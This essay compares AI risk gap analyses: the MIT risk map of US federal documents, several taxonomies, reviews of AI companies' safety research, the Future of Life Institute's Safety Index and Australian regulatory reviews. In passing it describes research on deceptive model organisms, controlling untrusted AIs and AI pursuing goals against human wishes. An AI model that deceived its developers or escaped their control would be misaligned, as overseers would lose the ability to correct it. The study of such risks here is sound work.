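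The current, more cautious explanation is that some topics may be more mature in policy debate, have legal or technical frameworks ready to use, or fit existing regulatory concepts better. This is better because a count of documents can't show what legislators prefer. A member of Congress who doesn't mention job losses in an AI bill may be addressing them in a labour bill. The older wording would have been more useful to a campaign for workers or artists, because it presented a pattern in the documents as a choice by legislators. There is no sign that a sponsor asked for the change, and researchers often make their claims more careful when they revise a draft.

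### Do the gaps suit the backers?

If Coefficient Giving's worry about worst-case risks from advanced AI had shaped the results, we would expect those risks to be among the least covered. The table uses counts from Hung and colleagues to compare the map's five least covered risks with four others closer to the funder's stated concerns.

| Risk | Federal documents that mention it | Match with the funder's concerns |
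|---|---|---|
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | Partial: about advanced AI, but not about danger to people |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | Good |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | Poor |
| Power centralisation | 21 | Partial: the category is largely about unequal benefits |
| Environmental harm | 38 | Poor |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human wishes | 38 | Very good |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | Good |
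| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | Very good |
| Competitive dynamics, or an AI race | 251 | Good |

The match is weak because two of the five headline gaps have little to do with worst-case risks, and an AI race, which Open Philanthropy once complained that officials neglected, is the fourth most mentioned of all 24 risks. Only 41 of the 251 documents that mention an AI race go into detail, so a determined advocate could still call it a gap, but Hung and colleagues don't. The count for weapons is slightly uncertain because they swapped the definitions of the weapons and fraud categories in their appendix, probably by accident.

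The most telling case is the risk that AI will pursue its own goals, which ties with environmental harm at 38 mentions in the federal documents. A team that wanted to please this funder could have listed the eight least covered risks, which would have included this one, or drawn the categories differently. The catalogue divides economic harm into power centralisation, devaluation of human effort, and inequality and worse jobs, and 36 federal documents mention the last of these. Merging the three would give a total of between 36 and 73 documents, depending on how much they overlap. If the total came to more than 38, as seems likely, the merged category would leave the bottom five and AI pursuing its own goals would enter it. The catalogue that Coefficient Giving paid for therefore probably keeps one of the funder's central worries off the list.

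The taxonomy favours the funder in one respect. AI welfare and multi-agent risks are among the least covered in the federal documents partly because each has its own category. Without those two categories, the three least covered risks would all be economic, which would suit the economists at MIT better than a funder worried about catastrophe.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's broader aim may matter more than any grant. It says it wants to increase the adoption of AI regulation and of best practice in managing AI risk, and almost any gap supports that case, whether it concerns runaway AI or electricity use. But the map's known errors make the law look more complete than it is, because the model used for coding gives governance language too much credit. A team that only wanted gaps would have had little reason to choose such a model or to warn readers about it.

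### Adding expert opinion

Hung and colleagues took the map's scores and asked a different question, whether federal documents pay most attention to the sectors most vulnerable to AI. They used documents with activity between January 2020 and January 2026 and divided the economy into 14 sectors. Experts had rated how vulnerable each sector is to each risk from 1 to 5, and the study compares those ratings with coverage:

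divergence = (rating − 1) / 4 − share

The first term turns the rating into a number between 0 and 1. The share is the proportion of documents mentioning the risk that also mention the sector. Experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to fraud and scams, but only 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance. With a rating of exactly 5, the divergence would be 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The researchers combine the divergences for all 24 risks by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root, which gives large divergences extra weight. A second version of the score also takes into account how detailed the documents are, and finance and health care come out worst on it.

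This formula gives nearly every sector a gap, because experts rated most sectors above the middle of the scale, while a typical document mentions only a few. For finance to have a gap of zero on fraud, every federal document about fraud would have to mention finance, including those about the armed forces. Hung and colleagues recognise this and ask readers to use the scores only to rank sectors.

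Even the ranking of sectors depends partly on the catalogue. No federal document mentions AI welfare, so every sector's score includes its full vulnerability rating for that risk, which differs between sectors. As a check, the researchers repeated the calculation without AI welfare. They could do less to correct for the experts' high ratings. Finance received the highest possible median rating for 17 of the 24 risks, which makes it hard to tell where the sector is most exposed. The panel was alarmed in general, judging 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes on current trends, as TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* reports.

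This study can't independently confirm the map because both use the same catalogue, archive and scores. The MIT team benefits from the study because it shows that the map is useful and identifies sectors for further research.

### Studies by an audit firm, a simulation team and a civil-rights group

Other kinds of organisation study similar documents to answer different questions. Eticas, a firm that audits AI systems, published its own catalogue in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026). Le and colleagues work mainly at Lida Safety, where they simulate how policies play out.

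| | Eticas | Le and colleagues | Pham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How can an auditor turn a named risk into a test result? | Can language models predict what a policy will do? | What do AI bills deal with, and which templates do they copy? |
| Corpus | 18 laws, standards and other risk frameworks | 1,233 policy documents, plus 57 cases coded by hand | 1,804 US bills from January 2023 to April 2025 |
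| Categories | 70 risks in 10 groups | Seven ways in which control of AI can fail | Seven topics drawn from the bills' own words |
| Main result on gaps | The main regulations predate AI agents | The type of failure is easier to agree on than the best repair | Deepfakes and task forces dominate; no list of gaps |
| What the maker gains | Demand for audits | Use of its simulator by governments | Better drafting of bills the ACLU supports |

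Pham and colleagues did not use a risk catalogue, so they can't report that a risk is missing. Their software sorted words that tend to occur together into 12 topics, which the researchers then combined by hand into seven. A subject that no bill mentions can't become a topic. AI welfare, which ranks last in the MIT map, would not appear at all with this method.

The topics can also hide a risk that bills do address. A Connecticut bill would create a task force to study AI and the state's workforce. Pham and colleagues use it as an example of a task-force bill, alongside more than 500 others. In the MIT catalogue, the same bill might count as coverage of inequality and jobs. A reader could conclude from one study that legislators ignore work and from the other that they have begun to study it, solely because the categories differ.

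The ACLU has a stake in some of the bills. It endorsed the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, which follows a template by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law almost sentence by sentence. *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, reports that 11 other bills share substantial language with this template. Fewer bills in early 2025 resembled a rival template that the software company Workday had reportedly promoted. The researchers suggest that press coverage and advocacy against the rival template may have contributed, which is a flattering explanation for an advocacy group to offer.

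Pham and colleagues count a bill as a copy only if at least ten sentences of the template closely match it. This cut-off excludes a Connecticut bill that journalists had linked to Workday and adds a bill from Oklahoma. The choice looks innocent, and the report shows little sign of slanting. The ACLU and Brown published a study of how to read bills with software, whereas an organisation that wanted to prove that legislators neglect civil rights could have searched for that gap directly. The report even uses the Act that the ACLU endorsed to show how circular definitions can make a bill ambiguous.

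Knowing that a rule covers a risk doesn't tell a reader whether the rule will work. Le and colleagues address this with the example of a levy on firms to retrain workers. A detailed levy would probably earn the top score for inequality and jobs on the MIT scale. It could still fail because firms move the work abroad, which Le and colleagues would classify as foreign free-riding, or because nobody is penalised for refusing to pay, which they would classify as an enforcement gap. Their other categories include rules that come too late, as in an Ebola outbreak where emergency authority arrived after early control had failed.

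To find the weak point in a rule, they multiply six factors:

C = r × a × v × e × t × h

Here r is how relevant the rule is to the failure, a is whether it reaches the people who matter, v is whether anyone can verify compliance, e is enforcement, t is timeliness, and h is whether the harm can be contained or reversed. In an invented example where five factors are 0.9 and enforcement is 0.1, the score is about 0.06. Raising enforcement to 0.9 lifts the score to about 0.53, while raising any other factor to 1 barely changes it. Le and colleagues use the formula to compare weak points and warn against reading the score as a probability.

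The evidence behind the categories is modest. Thirty of the 57 hand-coded cases are historical analogies from fields such as aviation and nuclear control. None of the 57 accounts of failure survived when an adversarial judge tried to refute every step, but 27 did after the researchers spelled out the reasoning for each step. In a separate test against official inquiries, the researchers identified the type of failure correctly in 8 of 11 cases. They conclude that most failures come from a few recurring mechanisms, but the coding was bound to produce a short list because they had chosen the seven mechanisms in advance.

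A list sorted by type of failure also reflects its maker's point of view. Besides foreign free-riding, the list includes leaks of AI capabilities, the spread of models that anyone can download, and rivalry that speeds up development. These are the concerns of people who see AI as a dangerous technology to contain. Discrimination and privacy have no category, so a weak anti-discrimination law would have to go under enforcement gaps or a similar category.

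Eticas has the most direct commercial interest. Galdon Clavell and colleagues complain that at least 74 AI risk taxonomies exist and that almost all only name risks. They show how an auditor could go further by testing whether an early version of GPT-4 reveals email addresses that a user has given it. In published test results, the model revealed none of the addresses when simply asked, 51% after one example of such a disclosure, and 84% after three. Their method rates the severity of these results as 1, 4 and 5, and the most severe result determines the grade, which is an E.

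The severity grade depends heavily on the threshold. For disclosure of this kind, the highest severity starts at 60%. When a model reveals personal data from its training, it starts at 30%, because the people affected don't know they are exposed. If the lower threshold applied to both, the 51% result would also get the highest severity. Eticas explains this distinction well, but it publishes its full method only for this risk and keeps the thresholds for other risks private. A client can look up many of the risks for free, but to reproduce the firm's grades it must rely on Eticas or devise its own scale.

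The firm's claim about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks largely on their own, also suits its business. Galdon Clavell and colleagues give agents a top-level category and find a "structural governance gap" because the main regulations came before agents were in wide use. A new category will nearly always look empty when an analyst checks older laws against it. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight, accuracy and robustness for high-risk systems, and an agent can be such a system even if the word doesn't appear in the law. Eticas may well be right that these duties are too general to guide an auditor, but that is a weaker claim than saying the law doesn't cover agents.

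The MIT map gives the claim some support, since only 9 federal documents mention multi-agent risks. However, that category mainly covers interactions between AI systems, rather than an agent working alone. Eticas also used the MIT catalogue as one of its reference frameworks, so the two sources aren't fully independent.

The map's finding on economic harm matches that of Franklin, who found economic and societal risks almost entirely unaddressed. The average score across all risks was only 0.64 out of 3. Franklin used a different catalogue and scored more strictly, so it is less likely that either study's categories or coder created the gap. But both studies looked at documents written about AI, so they would have missed any protection in labour, copyright or competition law.

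## Reviews of AI companies' research and safety practices

Gap analyses of AI companies are easier to compare than studies of the law because they repeatedly cover the same few firms. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI appear in two reviews of published safety research and in the AI Safety Index, a scorecard that the Future of Life Institute publishes about twice a year. The three analyses have different aims and identify different gaps, so comparing them gives some idea of how much an analysis's aims affect its findings when the companies are the same.

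### Published research

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, reviewed what these three companies published between January 2022 and July 2024. They wrote the review for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It was mainly meant for outside funders, who could waste money on research that the companies will do anyway. They found 80 papers relevant to preventing large-scale misuse or accidents and assigned each to one of 11 categories.

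| Category | Papers | Named as a gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | No |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | No |
| Robustness | 10 | No |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | No |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | No |
| Honest AI | 3 | No |
| Safety by design | 2 | Yes |
| Unlearning | 2 | No |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Yes |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Yes |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | No |

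Mechanistic interpretability means translating a model's internal workings into concepts that people can understand. Model organisms are simple AI systems that researchers build to deceive or misbehave, so that they can test safety techniques on them. Control means preventing damage from a model that may be working against its developer.

Delaney and colleagues identified gaps by counting the papers in each category and asking whether such research would help a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or make its products more useful. They found no company papers on control but did not call it a gap, because they saw nothing in the companies' incentives against it and expected more papers if outsiders showed that it worked. They expected less change for model organisms, because a company that builds deceptive AI may alarm the public, give regulators a reason to act and make itself easier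 to sue. The three gaps they named therefore depend partly on judgements about what companies will do, and another analyst could name control as a fourth from the same 80 papers.

Some of the counts depend on how Delaney and colleagues searched for papers. They included a paper only if it appeared on a company's website or its first author worked there, and they searched for preprints using particular words in titles. Google DeepMind's Melting Pot, a set of tests of how AI systems cooperate, did not meet these criteria, although the company has a team working on multi-agent questions. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that their count of zero for multi-agent safety understates what the companies do. They also corrected an earlier version of the review after finding that faulty code had left out relevant papers.

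Because the review covered only large-scale risks, bias, copyright and bad medical advice could not come up as gaps. Dividing the research into narrow categories also made small paper counts likely. If power-seeking, honesty, model organisms and control were a single category, it would have seven papers, close to the nine on safety evaluations, and model organisms would no longer stand out.

Delaney and colleagues drew the categories from conversations with experts and from existing research agendas, including one by Open Philanthropy and one co-written by David Krueger, who now grades companies for the AI Safety Index. The selection looks honest, since people who worry about catastrophe have thought hardest about how to divide up the research on preventing it. Their divisions also determine which small gaps a later count can find. Delaney and colleagues propose that governments, philanthropists,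 civil society or universities support the neglected categories. This proposal suits a think tank that planned to advise funders next, but the researchers also warn against choosing grants from their counts alone.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) studied some of the same papers in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* but made a very different complaint. They wrote for the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council, with funding from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. They drew partly on Delaney and colleagues' collection of papers from Anthropic and OpenAI, and added papers from Meta, Microsoft and six American universities. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classed 1,178 of them as safety or reliability research.

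Their eight categories are meant to cover a product's whole life:

- testing and evaluation
- alignment
- interpretability and transparency
- privacy and security
- ethics and bias
- agents, including systems of several agents
- policy and governance
- risks after release, such as addictive or manipulative chatbots

Strauss and colleagues found that company research concentrated on testing and alignment. They then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with eight high-risk areas, including medicine, finance, misinformation and copyright. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched.

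The 4% is a share of everything the companies published on generative AI. Only 16% of that was about safety, so no group of safety topics could have exceeded 16%. The result also depends on the keywords. Those listed for medicine are "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so a paper on diagnosing patients might not be counted.

The coding rule also made risks after release look more neglected. A language model assigned each safety paper to exactly one category, and it put several well-cited papers on sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter users, under alignment. Strauss and colleagues noticed this and counted papers on such behaviour separately. They still found the equivalent of only six by companies, after dividing credit for each paper among its authors' institutions.

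They blame the gaps on commercial incentives and on an "x-risk" ideology, a preoccupation with threats to human survival. Their own comparison with universities makes the commercial explanation less convincing. Universities don't sell chatbots, yet they do only slightly better, at 6%. Companies devote twice as large a share of their papers to factual errors and faulty code as universities do, presumably because errors put customers off. Universities do devote a larger share to medicine and misinformation.

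Strauss and colleagues can reply that academics neglect deployed AI because they can't see companies' records of what users ask and how systems respond. They therefore propose that companies open these records to outsiders under rules modelled on the reporting of financial trades. Academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would get more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could compel access. Companies and researchers who took part would have some protection from lawsuits.

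The AI Disclosures Project therefore concluded that AI companies should disclose more. The researchers acknowledge a flaw in their data that weakens their case, which suggests they did not arrange the study to reach this conclusion. The data omit about 13,000 citations of a famous OpenAI paper on training models with human feedback. Including them would have made influential company research look even more concentrated on alignment.

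The two reviews categorize research differently, so most of the gaps in one could not have appeared in the other. Delaney and colleagues had no category for medicine or copyright. They consider research on model organisms neglected, but Strauss and colleagues would count it as alignment, because they include deception and power-seeking in that category. Alignment is one of the two categories where Strauss and colleagues think companies already do the most.

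The reviews agree where their categories overlap. Both found many papers on making models behave as people want. Delaney and colleagues found none on interactions between AI systems, and Strauss and colleagues, whose broader category also includes single agents, call research in it "notably absent". Delaney's team focused on catastrophe, while Strauss's thinks that focus draws attention away from harms already under way, so the teams' aims don't easily explain either shared finding. However, some papers appear in both collections, which makes the agreement weaker evidence. The collections also end in July 2024 and March 2025, which is old for this field, so they are weak evidence of what companies publish on agents now.

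### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute openly aims to change what companies do. The latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. In a two-page summary, the institute explains that making safety practices visible and comparable should create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

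The institute's staff choose the indicators and the companies, then collect evidence from company documents, safety tests, research papers and news reports. For the summer edition, they also sent each company a 35-question survey on topics such as whistleblower protection and financial ties to outside testers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it.

Seven outside experts then read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in the domains they know best, deciding for themselves how much each indicator matters. The institute averages their grades into a score for each domain, then averages the six domain scores into an overall score. It publishes the evidence and some of the experts' comments but keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether one severe grader lowered a company's score.

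The institute says it chose graders for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of them have significant concerns about advanced AI, naming Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj. Another grader, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. The institute appears to count ties to companies, but not to campaigns, as conflicts of interest, as with the AI Risk Repository's declaration of interests.

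These convictions could affect the standard that a company has to meet. In a comment that the Future of Life Institute published with the results of the winter 2025 edition, Russell said he was looking for proof that companies could reduce the yearly risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million, the level he gives for nuclear reactors. He may be right to demand this, but every company fails if he grades by that standard. A reader who sees an F then can't tell whether the company did much worse than its rivals or whether they all missed a very strict standard.

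The table compares the summer grades with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Existential safety, winter 2025 | Existential safety, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | D | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | D | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | D | D |
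| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | F | F |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | F | F |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | Not included | F (0.33) | Not included | F |

Letter grades can make small changes look important. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C because its score dropped by 0.03, and the institute's text still gives it a C+ in one place. Two graders left and one joined between the two editions, which could easily account for a drop that small. The institute also added indicators for military use of AI and for how companies respond to serious incidents, so the "current harms" domain measures somewhat different things in the two editions.

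The larger changes in rank are better supported, though cooperation with the institute may have contributed to them. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the edition where it first answered the survey under the present format, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh after it stopped answering. Answering the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, where Meta went from D- to D+ and xAI from C to D. The survey also lets companies report good practices that outsiders can't see. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the growing number of replies "shows that they care", though it may also show that companies have learned how to get better grades.

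### The existential safety domain

The institute made existential safety a separate domain, which closely fits its campaign. The domain covers whether companies have a credible strategy for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, whether they monitor and control their models during internal use, how much relevant research they publish, and how much they support outside researchers. The institute acknowledges that the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address existential risk strategy. It justifies the addition with an article in *Science* by Yoshua Bengio and others, which Delaney and colleagues also cite to support their focus on large-scale risks.

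Another indicator, under information sharing, is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute had already included this question in the winter 2025 edition. A company that considers such a ban mistaken loses credit on this indicator, however carefully it tests its models. In the summer edition, the institute also urges Anthropic and Google DeepMind to restore earlier commitments to pause development when their models become too dangerous, a recommendation that fits its cause.

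Existential safety strategy was among the six domains of the first edition in 2024, according to an article by the United Nations University, so the institute did not invent the domain to suit the latest results. But the domain greatly affects how the results look. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) calls the whole winter edition an "existential safety index" in its headline, although existential safety makes up only a sixth of the overall score.

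Without the existential safety domain, Anthropic's overall score would rise from 2.66 to about 2.9, a B-. OpenAI would rise from C to C+, while Google DeepMind would stay at C and Meta at D+. Anthropic's figure is an estimate based on its six domain scores, which add up to about 16, and its D+ for existential safety, which stands for a score between 1.3 and 1.7 because the institute appears to round grades down.

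The institute emphasizes that no company scored above a C+, a finding that depends on including the existential safety domain. Without that domain, the nine companies would still rank in the same order, except that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, now 0.01 apart, might change places. Studies of company ratings separate disagreement between raters into differences of scope, measurement and weight. Whether to include existential safety is a difference of scope.

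A different scope could also have lowered the grades. The institute concedes that its "current harms" domain probably understates the harm AI does, because the domain relies on standard tests and documented incidents. It says the domain captures some problems poorly, including psychological harm, effects on education, environmental damage and concentration of power. An organisation that cared most about those problems might have given each its own domain and found the industry failing for other reasons.

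### Where different measures agree

The strongest evidence that the ranking reflects real differences between the companies comes from tests that the institute did not design. The index's "current harms" domain uses safety tests from Stanford University, the Center for AI Safety and the makers of the TrustLLM test. According to the institute, Anthropic and OpenAI score best on these tests and DeepSeek and Mistral do much worse, which matches the top and bottom of the overall ranking. Alibaba Cloud did better than the graders expected. The tests count toward the grades, so they are not a separate check on the index as a whole, but the graders had no control over how the models answered.

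Companies' participation in official schemes only partly matches their grades. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the three top-graded companies, filed detailed reports on their practices under a voluntary G7 scheme, while Meta, Mistral and xAI did not. The top three also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but so did Mistral, which the graders put last. Signing a code takes little effort, and the graders seem to have given Mistral little credit for it.

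Companies' self-reports agree with the grades even less. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI developers promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Anthropic and Meta now report that most of the measures in their frameworks are fully in operation, while the index describes OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's as in progress. By that measure Meta would tie with Anthropic for first place, but the graders ranked it fourth for safety frameworks, with a C-, behind Anthropic (B-), OpenAI (C+) and Google DeepMind (C).

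Meta's self-assessment and the graders' review could both be correct, because Meta reports how much of its own plan it has carried out, whereas the graders judge whether the plan is any good. A company can finish implementing a framework sooner if the framework requires less, and the graders complained that Meta's covers too narrow a range of risks and gives the board no power over model releases. A self-assessment can therefore make a company look good without containing anything false.

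The Future of Life Institute took its four indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' frameworks, and used evidence that SaferAI had collected. Its own panel did only the grading, so SaferAI's ratings are not a fully independent check on the panel's grades. If the two agree, that shows that both groups judged similar evidence in a similar way, but not that the indicators were the right ones, because both used the same set.

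Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how open companies are about their models rather than how safe they are. The choice of what to measure affects the grades companies receive. For information sharing, the institute's panel gave Anthropic a B+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B- each. For existential safety, it gave Anthropic and OpenAI a D+ each and Google DeepMind a D. These companies would therefore look much better on a scorecard limited to openness than on one limited to existential safety, even if the graders and the evidence were the same.

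Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind take the top three places in all six domains of the summer edition, sometimes tied with one another. A sponsor could therefore drop any domain without removing one of these companies from the top three, which is good evidence that the institute did not choose its domains to favour a particular company. The domains are not fully independent, though, because some experts graded more than one and may have given a company that impressed them in one domain the benefit of the doubt in another.

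Agreement about the ranking is limited evidence against a sponsor effect. The institute has no obvious reason to prefer Anthropic to OpenAI or Alibaba to Mistral, but it does have a reason to want the whole industry to look unprepared, because that supports its case for outside control. Testing for this effect would require comparing how severely different organisations grade the same practices, which a ranking doesn't show.

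Some of the institute's findings hold up even if one thinks it judges the companies too harshly, because they rely on the companies' own statements. OpenAI acknowledged in its survey answers that a model was in broad use inside the company before outsiders finished testing it. Strauss and colleagues, who disagree with the institute about which risks matter most, also want more access for outsiders and a larger role for auditors. Companies' reliance on checking themselves is a gap regardless of whether either group is right about extinction.

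MIT's work on companies has a broader scope, covering businesses that use AI as well as those that develop it. In slides for a talk, *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, Thompson asks how global companies respond to the top AI risks and where their management of those risks falls short. The MIT study of 200 large companies also recorded whether they publicly acknowledge AI risks, which a company can do without a plan for controlling superintelligence. The slides carry an endorsement from Bengio, lead author of the article behind the institute's existential safety domain, so even teams that ask different questions may rely on the same authorities.

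### Mistral's objection

Mistral, the French company that came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies like it that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In its view, outsiders can examine these models, and businesses that use them can add the safety controls they need.

The index's design gives this objection some support. One indicator measures whether a company prevents customers from fine-tuning a model (training it further) in ways that remove its safeguards. A developer can do little to prevent this once people have the model on their own computers. In the winter edition, the institute also advised Meta to be more cautious about releasing model weights, so it regards openness as a risk as well as a safeguard.

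Openness explains only a small part of Mistral's result, however. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments but has not published the safety framework they call for. It also has no published whistleblowing policy and did not answer the survey. A company can do all three and still release open-weight models. The fine-tuning indicator is one of nine in the current harms domain, where Mistral received an F. Even if the graders had given it Anthropic's B- for that entire domain, its overall score would have risen from 0.33 to about 0.8, enough for a D- and seventh place.

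Mistral has a better argument about what the index leaves out. It told Axios that it is also risky to let a handful of companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe, and that open models are a check on this concentration of power. None of the 37 indicators measures concentration of power directly, although the institute lists it among the harms its current approach misses. Adding such an indicator would probably improve Mistral's grade, and Mistral also has a commercial reason to want one because its business is open models.

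## Australia: a government inquiry and an advocacy group answer the same question

In August 2025, two Australian bodies gave the government nearly opposite advice about AI law. The Productivity Commission, an official advisory body, recommended looking for gaps in existing law before making any rules specific to AI. Two weeks later Good Ancestors, the charity that campaigns on catastrophic risks and is partly funded by Open Philanthropy, announced that experts had found the law inadequate against all five AI threats it had asked them about. Both were judging the same country's law in the same month, so the difference must come from their approaches.

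### The plan for mandatory guardrails

The Australian government's industry department began consulting on AI in June 2023 and concluded that existing rules were unfit for the risks AI poses. According to the Australian Academy of Science's *Is the Australian science system prepared for AI?*, the government's first response concentrated on finding regulatory gaps, particularly where harm could be substantial and irreversible. In August 2024 the department published ten voluntary "guardrails" for organisations that build or use AI, such as testing models and planning for risks. A month later it proposed making guardrails compulsory in high-risk settings. Ed Husic, the minister in charge, wanted an economy-wide approach to AI.

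The same government's 2024–25 budget also set aside $39.9 million over five years for AI policy, some of it for reviews of whether particular laws, such as those on health care and consumer protection, needed clarifying. (All sums in this section are in Australian dollars.) Ministers were therefore funding both a new set of rules and studies that might show the rules were unnecessary, so the government had no single view that a researcher could have tailored findings to.

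### What the Treasurer asked for

Treasurer Jim Chalmers ordered the inquiry in December 2024. In his terms of reference, printed in the final version of the Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), he asked for "priority reforms" that would raise productivity, with estimates of the benefits where possible. He also called for public consultation, an interim report in mid-2025 and a final report within twelve months.

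The terms don't mention AI. The Commission decided to devote its first chapter to AI and focus it on regulation. It gave several reasons, including the lack of international agreement on AI rules, industry's calls for certainty, and the government's proposals. The Commission therefore chose to apply the goal Chalmers had set to the guardrails. People running an inquiry into productivity will tend to treat a new rule as a cost that somebody has to justify. But the terms also mention living standards, better services and how households share the gains, and the Commission could have counted preventing harm under any of these.

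The Productivity Commission Act 1998 provides a legal basis for the Commission's independence and requires the people who lead an inquiry to disclose any interest, financial or otherwise, that could conflict with their duties. Stephen King, who led the inquiry with Julie Abramson, disclosed that he was also leading an official review of a data-sharing law and had a part-time post at Monash University, where he is associated with its Digital Lab. Neither role gives him an obvious stake in what happens to the guardrails. The Commission also thanks two law firms, one for hosting a discussion of copyright and the other for talks about the legal challenges of AI.

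These protections apply more to the Commission's answers than to the questions it is asked. A Treasurer who wants advice on growth can ask for it, and the Commission will give an honest, independent view on that topic.

### How the Commission looks for gaps

The Productivity Commission released its interim report on 5 August 2025. In the announcement, King warned that economy-wide rules aimed at AI could limit "a potentially enormous growth opportunity". One draft recommendation was to pause work on the mandatory guardrails until reviews of existing law were complete. Rountree, Lu and colleagues (2025) described the report as a very different and less interventionist vision of the regulator's role in *Harnessing AI and data through a new regulatory blueprint*, a commentary for the law firm Allens.

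Under the Commission's method, the agency that already regulates a field reviews its own laws. It asks how people in that field use AI or soon will, how much risk of serious harm each use adds, and whether existing law, perhaps with better guidance or enforcement, covers the added risk. The agency assesses each specific use of AI against what happens, or would happen, without it.

Suppose doctors miss 10 tumours in every 1,000 scans. If doctors who use AI miss 12, the added risk is 2 in 1,000, and the agency asks whether the law deals with it. If they miss 8, there is no added risk, even though the software still makes mistakes. Counting only the added risk prevents an agency from blaming AI for harm that would have happened anyway. This works well where somebody has measured the error rate without AI. Nobody has such a record for an AI system escaping human control, so analysts have to rely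 on their own beliefs to estimate the added risk.

The final report distinguishes four kinds of gap:

| Kind of gap | Example | First remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| AI creates a new harm or makes a rare one common | Sexual deepfakes | A law that bans the harm whatever tool causes it |
| A law covers the harm but may not apply when someone uses AI | Unclear meaning of "manufacturer" | Clearer definitions |
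| A law applies, but AI makes the harm much more likely | Fraud | Stronger enforcement or higher penalties |
| A law applies, but AI makes it hard to establish who is liable | Models whose workings nobody can inspect | Varies with the law |

Before it considers an AI-specific law, the government must show that it can't adapt existing law and that a "technology-neutral" law, one that applies whatever tool people use, wouldn't work. The Commission's model for such a law is a 2024 law against sharing sexual images without consent, which covers both real images and deepfakes. The Commission accepts that some technologies need their own rules, such as Australia's design standards for imported cars.

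### Medical devices and consumer law

The Commission presents the work of the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) as a template. The TGA regulates medicines and medical devices, including software that counts as a medical device. Its *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence* (July 2025) found the agency's existing legislation "largely appropriate" for the growing use of AI.

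The TGA looked only at laws it administers, leaving out privacy, cyber security and clinical practice because other bodies handle them. It held fourteen sessions with 305 people and received 53 written responses to a public paper. Many of those in the sessions came from groups the TGA already consults, such as its technical reference group on medical software and its working group of consumers. Most agreed that the framework was robust and blamed many of the problems on poor communication about how it applies. Their evidence is useful because they know the rules well, but they are also the people most likely to be comfortable with those rules.

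The review still found many problems. For example, developers of digital scribes, which write up a doctor's notes from a consultation, say their programs only summarise and are therefore not medical devices. But users told the TGA that scribes often suggest diagnoses or treatments the doctor hasn't mentioned, which would make them devices that need approval before sale. Some companies may therefore be breaking the law already. The TGA can call its legislation appropriate because the law covers these products, but that does little to protect a patient whose doctor uses an unapproved one. *TGA publishes consultation findings* (Gordon, Wolbers and colleagues, 2025), written by lawyers at MinterEllison, reports that the agency signalled more enforcement and recommended a review of scribes and an urgent review of digital mental health tools.

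In many of its other findings, the TGA calls for more review, including of who counts as a "manufacturer" and who is responsible when an AI system does something the law forbids. The agency also says that its framework should react to developments abroad and to specific risks "rather than proactive[ly]" anticipate them. It wants to stay aligned with larger countries because more than 85% of the devices supplied in Australia, excluding the simplest kinds, rely on overseas certificates. This policy is sensible for a small market, but it is also a decision about how much risk to accept while waiting, which comparing laws with risks can't settle.

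The Commission calls the TGA's review particularly rigorous but suggests that future reviews also name the specific AI risks each change would address. This is a large omission in a template, because without a list of risks, an agency can show that its law applies to AI products but not which AI risks the law misses.

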